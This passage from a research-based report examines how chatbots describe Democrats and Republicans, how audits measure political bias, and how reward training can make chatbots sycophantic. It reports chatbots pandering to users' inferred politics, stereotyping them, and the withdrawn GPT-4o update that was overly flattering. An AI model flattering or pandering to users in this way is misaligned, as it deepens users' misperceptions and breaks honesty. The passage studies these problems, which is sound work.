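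Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on beliefs about partisans' support for violence. They plan to examine each of their five rankings more closely in later papers, which could show whether the Challenging Stereotypes ranking changed what people believed about Democrats and Republicans.

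## Do chatbots describe the parties accurately?

Researchers and AI companies run three kinds of political audit on chatbots. Only one, the accuracy audit, checks whether a chatbot's claims about each party's supporters are true.

| Audit | What it asks | What the answers are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Are the model's own political answers closer to those of Democrats or Republicans? | The answers of voters or politicians |
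| Even-handedness | Does the model help both sides equally well? | Its answer to the mirror-image request |
| Accuracy | Are its claims about each party's supporters true? | Surveys of those supporters |

A chatbot can take no side, treat the parties alike and still describe them inaccurately. For example, it might claim that 70 per cent of Democrats want to abolish the police and that 70 per cent of Republicans want to end all immigration, and both figures could be far too high. Another chatbot might argue for higher taxes at every opportunity and still report correctly what each party's supporters want.

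### Lean and even-handedness

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 survey questions to place a range of models on the same scale as voters. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model fell on the Democratic side, and xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average.

Readers' judgements can rank the models differently. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes a study in which Americans judged models' answers to contentious questions and rated Grok the most left-wing. The studies may have used different versions of Grok, but the method also matters. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models and concludes that a model's measured lean depends on the test.

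The leading developers prefer to measure even-handedness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A second model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a personal opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier ones. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

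OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. A pair passes if both answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic designed the test, which included its own models, and used Claude as the grader, but GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades 92 per cent of the time. However, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded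 helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

These tests can detect unequal treatment, but neither company's grading criteria include checking claims about partisans against survey data. One of OpenAI's sample questions asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border. A model could score well by explaining their reasons fairly, without mentioning how many conservatives hold that view. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. That is closer to accuracy, but people may recognise a view as typical of their party and still be wrong about how many members share it.

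### How an accuracy audit works

An accuracy audit applies the method for measuring people's perception gaps to a model:

1. Researchers choose questions that large samples of each party's supporters have recently answered about themselves.
2. They ask the model where each party's supporters stand on average, and what share of them would choose each answer.
3. They repeat every question many times, vary the wording and the order of the parties, and note which version of the model they used and whether it could search the web.
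4. They compare the model's averages and shares with the survey results, and with the guesses people make about the same questions.
5. They count refusals and report them separately.

Asking for the shares matters because repeating a question does not show how much a party's members differ in the model's description. A model that answers "6" twenty times is consistent, but its answers don't imply that all Republicans would answer 6. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found, using 84 survey questions, that asking for shares also tends to give better results than having a model play many individuals and adding up their answers.

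Refusals can make a model look better than it is. In a side experiment, Jeoung and colleagues asked models whether 3,547 political statements were true. Llama 2 answered 73 per cent of them, but only 4 per cent when the researchers named the speaker's party. Its accuracy seemed to rise from 55 to 60 per cent, but the second figure is based on only about 135 answers.

### Do models exaggerate more than people?

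In their main study, Jeoung and colleagues asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on topics including abortion, defence spending and health insurance. They repeated each question 20 times and compared the models' answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves and where survey respondents placed the parties. They also used a questionnaire about five moral concerns (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) that 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans had completed.

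The table gives the average γ, the size of the exaggeration relative to the true difference between the parties, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Election survey | Moral concerns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 0.45 (0.67) |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.60 (1.13) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 0.02 (0.54) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 0.90 (0.51) |
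| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | −0.33 (2.18) |
| People | 0.44 (1.16) | – |

If Democrats average 3.5 on a seven-point scale and Republicans 4.5, a γ of 0.44 would put the Republican average at 4.9, GPT-4's 0.89 would put it at 5.4, and GPT-3.5's 1.66 would put it at 6.2.

All six models had a higher average γ than people on the election questions. But γ varied so much between questions that, by a rough calculation, only GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro clearly exaggerated more than people. The formula treats Republicans as group A, so the figures seem to leave out errors about Democrats. In a separate check, GPT-4 placed Republicans about 0.5 points too far to the right and Democrats about 1.5 points too far to the left.

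There were no human guesses for the moral questionnaire, so it can't show whether models exaggerate more than people do. Llama 3 8B was the exception on this questionnaire, as it tended to understate how much Republicans care about authority, loyalty and purity.

The models' errors also seemed to be larger when a party's most distinctive answer was not its most common one. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, but the answer that most set Republicans apart from Democrats was 6. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2 points too high on this question. It placed them 0.9 points too high on the general liberal-conservative scale, where 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer. The other three models compared showed the same pattern, though the comparison covers only two questions.

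Two features of the study probably make the models look worse. As in the election survey, the questions were about "the Democratic Party" rather than its supporters, and models may take that phrase to mean politicians more often than people do. The researchers also appear to have pooled surveys from several decades, since one question has more than 17,000 Republican respondents. Respondents were guessing about the parties of their own time, but the models were probably describing recent parties, which are further apart, so even a model that described today's parties accurately would seem to exaggerate.

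Jeoung and colleagues also tried three remedies: explaining to the model how people come to exaggerate group differences, asking it to give reasons, and showing it its first answer and asking for a revision. They measured the results with κ (kappa), which compares how strongly a model links a party to its most distinctive answer with how common that answer actually is in the party. On the election questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the remedy. Qwen2.5's κ started at 11 and hardly changed, while the first remedy raised Llama 3 8B's κ from 11 to 17.

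A lower κ does not necessarily mean a more accurate description. κ is high when a model keeps giving the same answer, so a prompt that made the model's answers more varied would lower κ even if the average answer stayed just as wrong.

### Evidence from newer models

These models are now old, and no published study seems to have repeated the test on current ones. The closest evidence is from *When Synthetic Users Fail*, in which Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer survey questions as people with particular characteristics. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers those characteristics explained. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

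Those are extreme cases. Across all the American questions and characteristics, Sonnet 4.6 typically overstated the explained share by 8 to 10 percentage points. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, overstated it by about 3 points, so a more capable model is not necessarily less prone to stereotypes.

Models also exaggerated the differences between groups in other recent tests. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) reports that three of the models it tested overstated Democratic voters' contact with Democrats and understated Republican voters' contact with Democrats. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted the overall vote to within 3.1 points but was off by up to 10.8 points for large groups. Its most consistent errors were to overstate the voting differences between men and women and between people with more and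 less education.

None of these studies tested how a chatbot answers when asked, as a user might, what Democrats or Republicans think. They make it likely that current models still exaggerate some group differences, but they can't show how far a current chatbot misstates the parties' views.

### Does a model play a partisan as a member or an outsider?

A user can also ask a chatbot to speak as a supporter of the other party. To do this well, the chatbot has to reflect how supporters see their party as well as what its policies are. For example, Republicans usually give a more favourable answer than Democrats when asked whether Republicans would break democratic rules. A model trained mainly on what opponents say about Republicans might describe Republican policies correctly but answer this question as a Democrat would.

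Kang and colleagues gave simulated partisans the questions from three earlier surveys and checked whether they disagreed with each other as much as real partisans did. The hostility gap is how differently the two sides rate the same party on traits such as morality and intelligence, and the subversion gap is how differently they judge its willingness to undermine democracy. The meta-perception gap is how far they misjudge the other side's ratings.

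In the simplest method, the researchers gave the model a list of characteristics such as age, income and party. In their own method, they gave it a life story written as a long interview, which another model had checked for contradictions. They also tested a more elaborate method, in which GPT-4o first analysed a person's story from the viewpoint of several experts and then predicted the person's answers. The table shows the gaps reported for Republicans. Its figures for lists and life stories come from Qwen2.5, one of the models tested with them.

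| Gap | People | Qwen2.5, list | Qwen2.5, life story | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.61 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.49 |
| Subversion | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Meta-perception | 1.18 | 4.50 | 1.06 | 0.41 |

With only a list, Qwen2.5's simulated Democrats and Republicans rated the parties almost identically, so the assigned party barely affected the model's answers. The life story brought all three gaps closer to the human gaps, though the simulated partisans were still much less hostile than real ones. Longer and more consistent stories generally worked better.

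GPT-4o came close to the human hostility gap, but its answers varied too little. Their spread, calculated by dividing the gap by its reported effect size, was about 0.40, compared with about 0.71 for people. For Democrats, GPT-4o's meta-perception gap was slightly negative, while real partisans err in the opposite direction.

Apart from GPT-4o, Kang and colleagues used models that had not yet been trained as assistants, because they think assistant training makes answers more uniform. A user who asks a chatbot to "answer as a Republican" is also unlikely to supply a life story. The results are therefore a better guide to how researchers might simulate partisans than to what a commercial chatbot would say.

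Chatbots can make simulated partisans too polarised and too uniform. When ChatGPT 3.5 simulated 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election surveys, its average ratings of social groups were close to the real ones. But the simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did. Such errors reached 10 to 20 degrees on the feeling thermometer, and the simulated ratings varied too little from person to person.

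A model that gives plausible partisan answers may still mispredict how partisans change their minds. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared simulated voters with 526 real ones who had read balanced briefings and discussed them in person. The real voters' hostility to their opponents fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell by 1.04 points among voters simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose by 0.50 among those simulated by GPT-5.1.

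Wali and Tayyab argue that GPT-5.1 relied on partisan stereotypes. That may be right, but the comparison with people is not exact, because the models read the briefings without the discussions. When the researchers replaced the briefings with irrelevant articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger change than people showed after days of political briefings and discussions.

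### Why a model might describe a group as outsiders do

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons why training could produce these errors. Text that mentions a group often comes from people outside it, while members usually write without stating their identity. Training also rewards the most likely continuation of a text, which favours a group's typical answer over its less common ones.

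Researchers compared what four models from 2023 wrote with what 3,200 people wrote. Some of the models' imitations, such as those of people with impaired vision, were closer to what outsiders wrote than to what members wrote. The researchers did not test political parties. Partisans often state their party when they write about politics, so models may have more to learn from them, but partisans also write a great deal about their opponents.

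Models may also invent differences between the parties, which γ cannot describe because there is no true difference to compare them with. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people and models how different groups would interpret arbitrary stimuli. People exaggerated real differences, while the models produced stereotypes with little connection to how the groups had answered.

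### When does a model's error become a user's error?

A false description can mislead only people who see and believe it. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that roughly 25 per cent of American adults use chatbots daily, but few of their conversations are likely to be about the other party's supporters.

People seem willing to accept a chatbot as a guide to a party. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants rated how accurately the chatbot represented its assigned party at or above the midpoint of the scale, although the researchers had decided in advance whether it would agree with participants. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they were told it was biased against their party. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see such a bias. A Republican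 who distrusts ChatGPT may therefore reject its descriptions of Democrats, whether they are true or false.

The effect also depends on what the user already believed. Suppose 40 per cent of Republicans oppose background checks for gun buyers, and a chatbot wrongly puts the figure at 55. The table shows what happens if two Democrats each move halfway from their own estimate to the chatbot's.

| | Estimate before (%) | Estimate after (%) | Error before (points) | Error after (points) |
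|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Democrat | 80 | 67.5 | 40 | 27.5 |
| Second Democrat | 42 | 48.5 | 2 | 8.5 |

A chatbot's false answer about Republicans can make a Democrat's view of them more accurate if the Democrat's own guess was even further from the truth, but less accurate if the guess was closer. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports something like the first case. Its Republican chatbot was more extreme than real Republicans on the environment, but still closer to them than Democrats' guesses were.

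The averages from Jeoung and colleagues suggest the opposite. If people exaggerate by 0.44 and GPT-4 by 0.89, a typical person who moved towards GPT-4's answer would become less accurate. To predict whether a chatbot will help or mislead its users, researchers have to ask the users and the model the same questions.

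## Do chatbots tell partisans what they want to hear?

A chatbot's answers about politics can depend on who is asking. If it tells a Democrat and a Republican that their own side is right, it may confirm the misperceptions of both. Researchers would miss this if they asked every question as the same neutral user, so they have to vary the user as well as the question.

### How training can reward agreement

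Chatbot training relies partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 0.4 gives about 60 per cent. Developers then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers while staying close to its starting point. In the standard version, training maximises the average of:

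r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) ÷ p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the chatbot now gives a particular answer, and p₀ was the probability before this stage of training. The number β (beta) sets the penalty for moving away from p₀, which helps prevent the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to score well.

The formula contains no term for truth or for agreement, so the result depends on which answers people prefer. Suppose a user writes that all Republicans want to ban abortion, and the model can either agree or correct her. Before training, the model agrees 20 per cent of the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the model would agree if training fully maximised the formula.

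| Penalty (β) | Agrees after training (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 94 |

When the penalty is weak, a mild preference for agreement makes the chatbot agree almost every time, and an equally mild preference for correction would make it almost never agree. Real training stops short of this ideal and uses other rewards too, but it still pushes the chatbot towards the response people prefer.

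The reward model scores each answer together with the user's message, so it can learn to give higher scores to answers that match the opinion in the message. This would make the chatbot agree with both Democrats and Republicans.

Paid raters usually have instructions to follow and some time to check facts. Users who press a thumbs-up button are often judging an answer about their own opinion, so adding their ratings to the reward could strengthen the pressure to agree with users. A company could also reward return visits, as feeds do. That reward would depend on whether the user came back, regardless of whether the answer was honest or annoyed her.

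In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. This is the best-documented case of user ratings making a chatbot more sycophantic, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its explanation did not specifically address political answers.

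People seem to like flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that sycophantic AI made people more eager to keep using it, although their experiments dealt with personal conflicts rather than politics.

### An audit with artificial partisans

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to a user's politics. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five types of user: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. These personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations of persona and tone 100 times. The personas argued for their views but never stated their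 ideology.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The persona ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had convinced the chatbot, and another if it judged that it never would | The chatbots moved towards the persona's view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations |
| Similarity | Software compared the meaning of the persona's and the chatbot's messages | Similarity rose slightly during conversations |
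| Sources | The chatbot recommended news outlets | 95 per cent of Grok's recommendations of right-wing outlets went to the two conservative personas |
| Factual confidence | After the conversation, the chatbot rated its confidence in three facts from 0 to 100 | Both chatbots' confidence varied with the persona's politics |

ChatGPT and Grok both adjusted their news recommendations to the persona. But ChatGPT recommended liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of personas, while Grok did the same with conservative outlets, especially Fox News.

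After each conversation, the researchers also asked open questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly denied this in about 60 to 70 per cent of its answers to the right-wing populist persona, compared with over 85 per cent for the centrist and liberal personas. Grok did so in about 75 per cent of its answers to liberals and 65 per cent to the populist. Most of the softer answers mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before stating that investigations had found no evidence, so they were more hesitant but not false.

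On the other two open questions, the chatbots hardly adapted. In almost every conversation, ChatGPT rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good, and Grok did so in at least 85 per cent of conversations with each persona. Both nearly always attributed global warming to human activity. The chatbots therefore seem to have adjusted their tone where they could hedge, but given both sides the same facts.

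### What counts as agreement?

The figure of 60 to 90 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because the persona judged its own success. Its instructions were to persuade the chatbot and to stop once it had succeeded, and a language model with those instructions may count a polite concession as success.

Based on the conversations, GPT-4o classified the personas as having held their own positions in over 85 per cent of cases for most combinations. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have seemed to agree only because the persona had moved towards it. But this classification does not test whether the persona was right that the chatbot had agreed.

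Many of the personas' claims were also reasonable. The liberals argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, which is true, and the populist argued that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, which few people would dispute. An honest chatbot should agree with both. Bisbee and colleagues treat agreement in more than half of conversations as a sign of pandering, but the right benchmark depends on how many of the claims were reasonable.

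The similarity measure has a related problem. The researchers found that replies were closer to the statements they answered than to statements the same persona had made on the same topic in other conversations. This shows that the chatbot was responding to what the persona had just said, which it would also do in a detailed rebuttal.

The open question about illegal voting is better evidence, because every persona's chatbot answered the same question. The difference on that question was roughly 15 to 25 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Grok. But the populist persona had just spent the conversation arguing that the electoral system is open to manipulation, so the chatbot may have been responding to those arguments rather than to the user's politics.

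That explanation doesn't account for the restaurant recommendations. ChatGPT recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the progressive persona about three times as often as to any other, although nobody had argued about food. It also made 66 per cent of its recommendations of George Orwell's books to the right-wing populist. The chatbots evidently inferred what kind of person the user was and applied stereotypes about what such people like.

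Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as upper bounds, because the personas expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users do. To check for adaptation in ordinary use, they used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations between real people and ChatGPT. In 7,674 of these conversations, they scored the user's and ChatGPT's political language separately, from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to 1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). They left out conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

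For each extra point on the user's score, ChatGPT's score was 0.32 points higher. The figure was the same when the researchers compared conversations on the same topic, and it rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same person. ChatGPT therefore repeats some of the vocabulary that real users give it. But a chatbot can repeat a user's term while disagreeing with them. For example, the reply "there is no evidence of widespread voter fraud" uses a conservative term but contradicts the person who used it. The logs also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

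### Different companies, different behaviour

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) shows that chatbots do not all accommodate the same users. The study randomly assigned a political identity to the user in 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies, and counted a refusal to answer as a result in its own right. Every system went along with the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, so all of them were able to accommodate people. On abortion they behaved very differently:

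| System | What it did on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT | Engaged with every user and mirrored their view |
| Grok | Accommodated only conservatives |
| Claude | Answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time, and almost nobody else |
| Gemma | Refused everyone |

A single rate of political sycophancy for chatbots in general would not show these differences. The systems also inferred a user's general ideology, so a remark about abortion could affect a later answer on another topic.

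This kind of inference may also distort the tests of political lean described earlier. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) analysed 30,990 answers from six models to three standard tests and found the usual lean to the left. The answers shifted when the prompt contained a cue that the person asking had different politics. The study concludes that models make assumptions about who is asking even without such a cue, and that part of the measured lean comes from tailoring answers to that assumed person. It acknowledges that the models may instead have treated the cue as an instruction to answer in a particular way.

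### Do agreeable chatbots change people's views?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their design. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some talked to a version told to validate their views, some to one told to challenge them, and some to one without special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

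Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. If supporters and opponents of gun control each moved 2.68 points outwards, the distance between them would grow by about 5.4 points, a noticeable change for one short conversation. However, the GPT model without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, though the researchers had expected it to.

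The third experiment, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Validating chatbots made people more extreme than challenging ones did, but only when both supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. One-sided evidence therefore seems to change minds more than praise does.

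Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found what looks like the opposite. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest savings. Few of the decisions were political, though in one, participants rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes.

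The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the conversation left people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would otherwise have been, closing about a fifth of the gap between them. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

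Part of this convergence may be an artefact. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so random changes of mind would also have brought the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced the choices in those three tasks with people's certainty about them, the convergence shrank to 0.13 SD. They found no sign of this problem in the other tasks. People also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which random changes would not explain.

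### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested an ordinary chatbot and a more agreeable one, and the results conflict less when set side by side.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to be more agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to divisive political issues | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme by 2.68 points |
| Mostly non-political decisions | Opposite-leaning groups 0.22 SD closer | No significant change in the gap |

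In the second study, the more agreeable chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations from 62 to 77 per cent, and the convergence disappeared. Extra sycophancy pushed people towards their original views in both studies. The headlines differ mainly because one focuses on the chatbot that researchers told to validate people and the other on the ordinary chatbot.

The subject probably explains the rest. Someone deciding how to divide money between two investments may not have thought of the main arguments, so even a slanted answer can teach her something. Most people have heard the arguments about gun control many times, so an ordinary chatbot may have little new to tell them, while a one-sided list of facts gives them new support for a view they already hold. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved. Testing this explanation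 would require a single experiment that uses the same chatbots and outcome measures for political and non-political questions.

The chatbots companies sell may be less agreeable than the validating versions. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1. All raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more agreeable chatbot. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. However, these messages were about the 30 decisions, and a model might respond differently to an angry partisan.

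Users may not reward companies for making chatbots even more agreeable. Participants found the more agreeable chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people consistently preferred a validating chatbot, but the alternative was one that challenged them. People may want a chatbot to be on their side without wanting it to agree with everything.

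### How selected evidence makes people surer

One-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why with a model of a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The user tells a chatbot her best guess, and the chatbot gives her examples. An unbiased chatbot draws the examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them as if her guess were true. She assumes the examples are unbiased in both cases.

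Suppose a Democrat thinks the share of Republicans who oppose background checks for gun buyers is equally likely to be 80 or 40 per cent. The true figure is 40, but she guesses 80 and asks a chatbot what individual Republicans think. Each opponent it describes doubles her odds that the figure is 80, and each supporter divides them by three. An unbiased chatbot would typically give her four opponents in every ten examples, and a sycophantic one would give her eight. The table shows how sure she would then be that the figure is 80.

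| Examples seen | Unbiased chatbot (%) | Sycophantic chatbot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 13 | 84 |
| 10 | 2 | 97 |

The sycophantic chatbot need not invent anyone, because real Republicans hold both views. It misleads her only by choosing which ones to mention.

If another Democrat with the same doubts guessed 40, the sycophantic chatbot would make him almost certain of 40. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people pick their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, the group's average belief does not change. Each person becomes more certain without the group as a whole getting closer to the truth.

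In a test of the idea, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess, and GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule, compared with 8.4 per cent when the chatbot chose sequences to fit their guesses and 5.9 per cent when it had no special instructions. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the explicitly sycophantic ones did.

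A version told to praise people, but not which numbers to show them, did no worse than the ordinary one, at 11.8 per cent. This fits the finding that selected facts matter more than validation. But a number puzzle has an exact answer and no political stakes, and people rarely use a chatbot to generate examples this way.

The model also depends on the user taking the evidence at face value. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical study, considers an AI that tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can correct for it, although they still learn less than from a neutral adviser. Users who underestimate it give the AI's agreement too much weight as evidence.

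The evidence is mixed on whether users discount a chatbot's flattery. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount it. But participants in the political experiments saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. People may be worst at noticing a chatbot's bias when it agrees with their politics.

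### Flattery and a fixed slant

A chatbot that flatters everybody can push partisans further apart, while one that favours one party can move them all in the same direction. Suppose a Democrat's view on an issue is at 30 on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), and a Republican's is at 70. If a chatbot with a liberal slant moves each of them by 5 points, they end up at 25 and 65, still 40 points apart. If a flattering chatbot moves each by 5 points, they end up at 25 and 75, which is 50 points apart.

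Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested chatbots with a fixed political slant on 299 Democrats and Republicans. They instructed GPT-3.5 to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling participants. In one task, people acted as a city's mayor and divided a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first version, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows the average changes among people whose chatbot had the opposite politics.

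| Budget area | Democrats with conservative chatbot (points) | Republicans with liberal chatbot (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved towards the chatbot's side, although the last change among Republicans was not clearly different from zero. In a second task, on topics people knew little about, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), the slanted chatbots moved opinions in five of eight comparisons with the neutral one. The researchers had told the slanted chatbots which side to take on each topic. The results show that a strong slant can shift the opinions of people in both parties, but not that the milder lean of a commercial chatbot does so.

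In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants who noticed the slant were no less affected by it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that warning people of bias before the conversation weakened ChatGPT's influence. These findings seem to conflict, but Fisher and colleagues only compared people who happened to notice a slant with people who didn't, and those groups may have differed in other ways.

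A chatbot with a fixed political slant keeps the parties the same distance apart only if their supporters use the same chatbots. If Democrats chose a liberal chatbot and Republicans a conservative one, each group would hear mostly its own side's views, even if neither chatbot adapted to its user.

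## Do conversations with a chatbot change how people see the other party?

Most experiments with political chatbots measure whether a conversation changes the user's own opinions. A smaller group tests whether it changes the user's beliefs about the other party's supporters and warmth towards them. In most of this smaller group, researchers told the chatbot to play a supporter of one of the parties.

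### A chatbot in place of an opponent

Friendly contact between members of two groups tends to reduce prejudice, although psychologists disagree about how strong the evidence is. Many partisans avoid such contact. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five experiments, with 3,960 American partisans in total, that tested whether a chatbot can stand in for a person from the other party.

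The first experiment tested whether people would accept a chatbot in place of a human opponent. The researchers repeatedly asked 608 people to choose between talking about immigration with an out-party supporter for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for a varying number of minutes. On average, people would think about death for 9.7 minutes to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid a chatbot. The medians were much closer, at 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so most of the difference comes from a minority who strongly dislike the idea of talking to a real opponent. Some participants did go on to talk to a real opponent, and the researchers found no insults or name-calling in those conversations.

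In the second experiment, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans gave their views on six statements about the environment, such as "I am concerned about wasting the resources of our planet". They also guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Each person then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about that party's views on environmental policy. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had instructions to answer as a consumer who identified with the party, but no script. Afterwards, people's guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Their warmth towards the other party had risen by 4.3 degrees, and their warmth towards their own had fallen by about 1 degree.

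This experiment had no control group. Ahler and Sood found that people became warmer towards the other party just from estimating its make-up, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole rise. The third experiment addressed this by randomly assigning 679 Democrats to talk to a Republican chatbot, argue with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or play the video game Space Invaders. Their average ratings of Republicans were 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 degrees, respectively. The last two groups gave almost the same rating, so chatting to a machine does not by itself seem to make people warmer.

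The group that talked to the Republican chatbot had 198 people, while the other two had 244 and 237. If the rules for excluding inattentive participants removed more people from that group, those who remained may have been unusually willing to listen.

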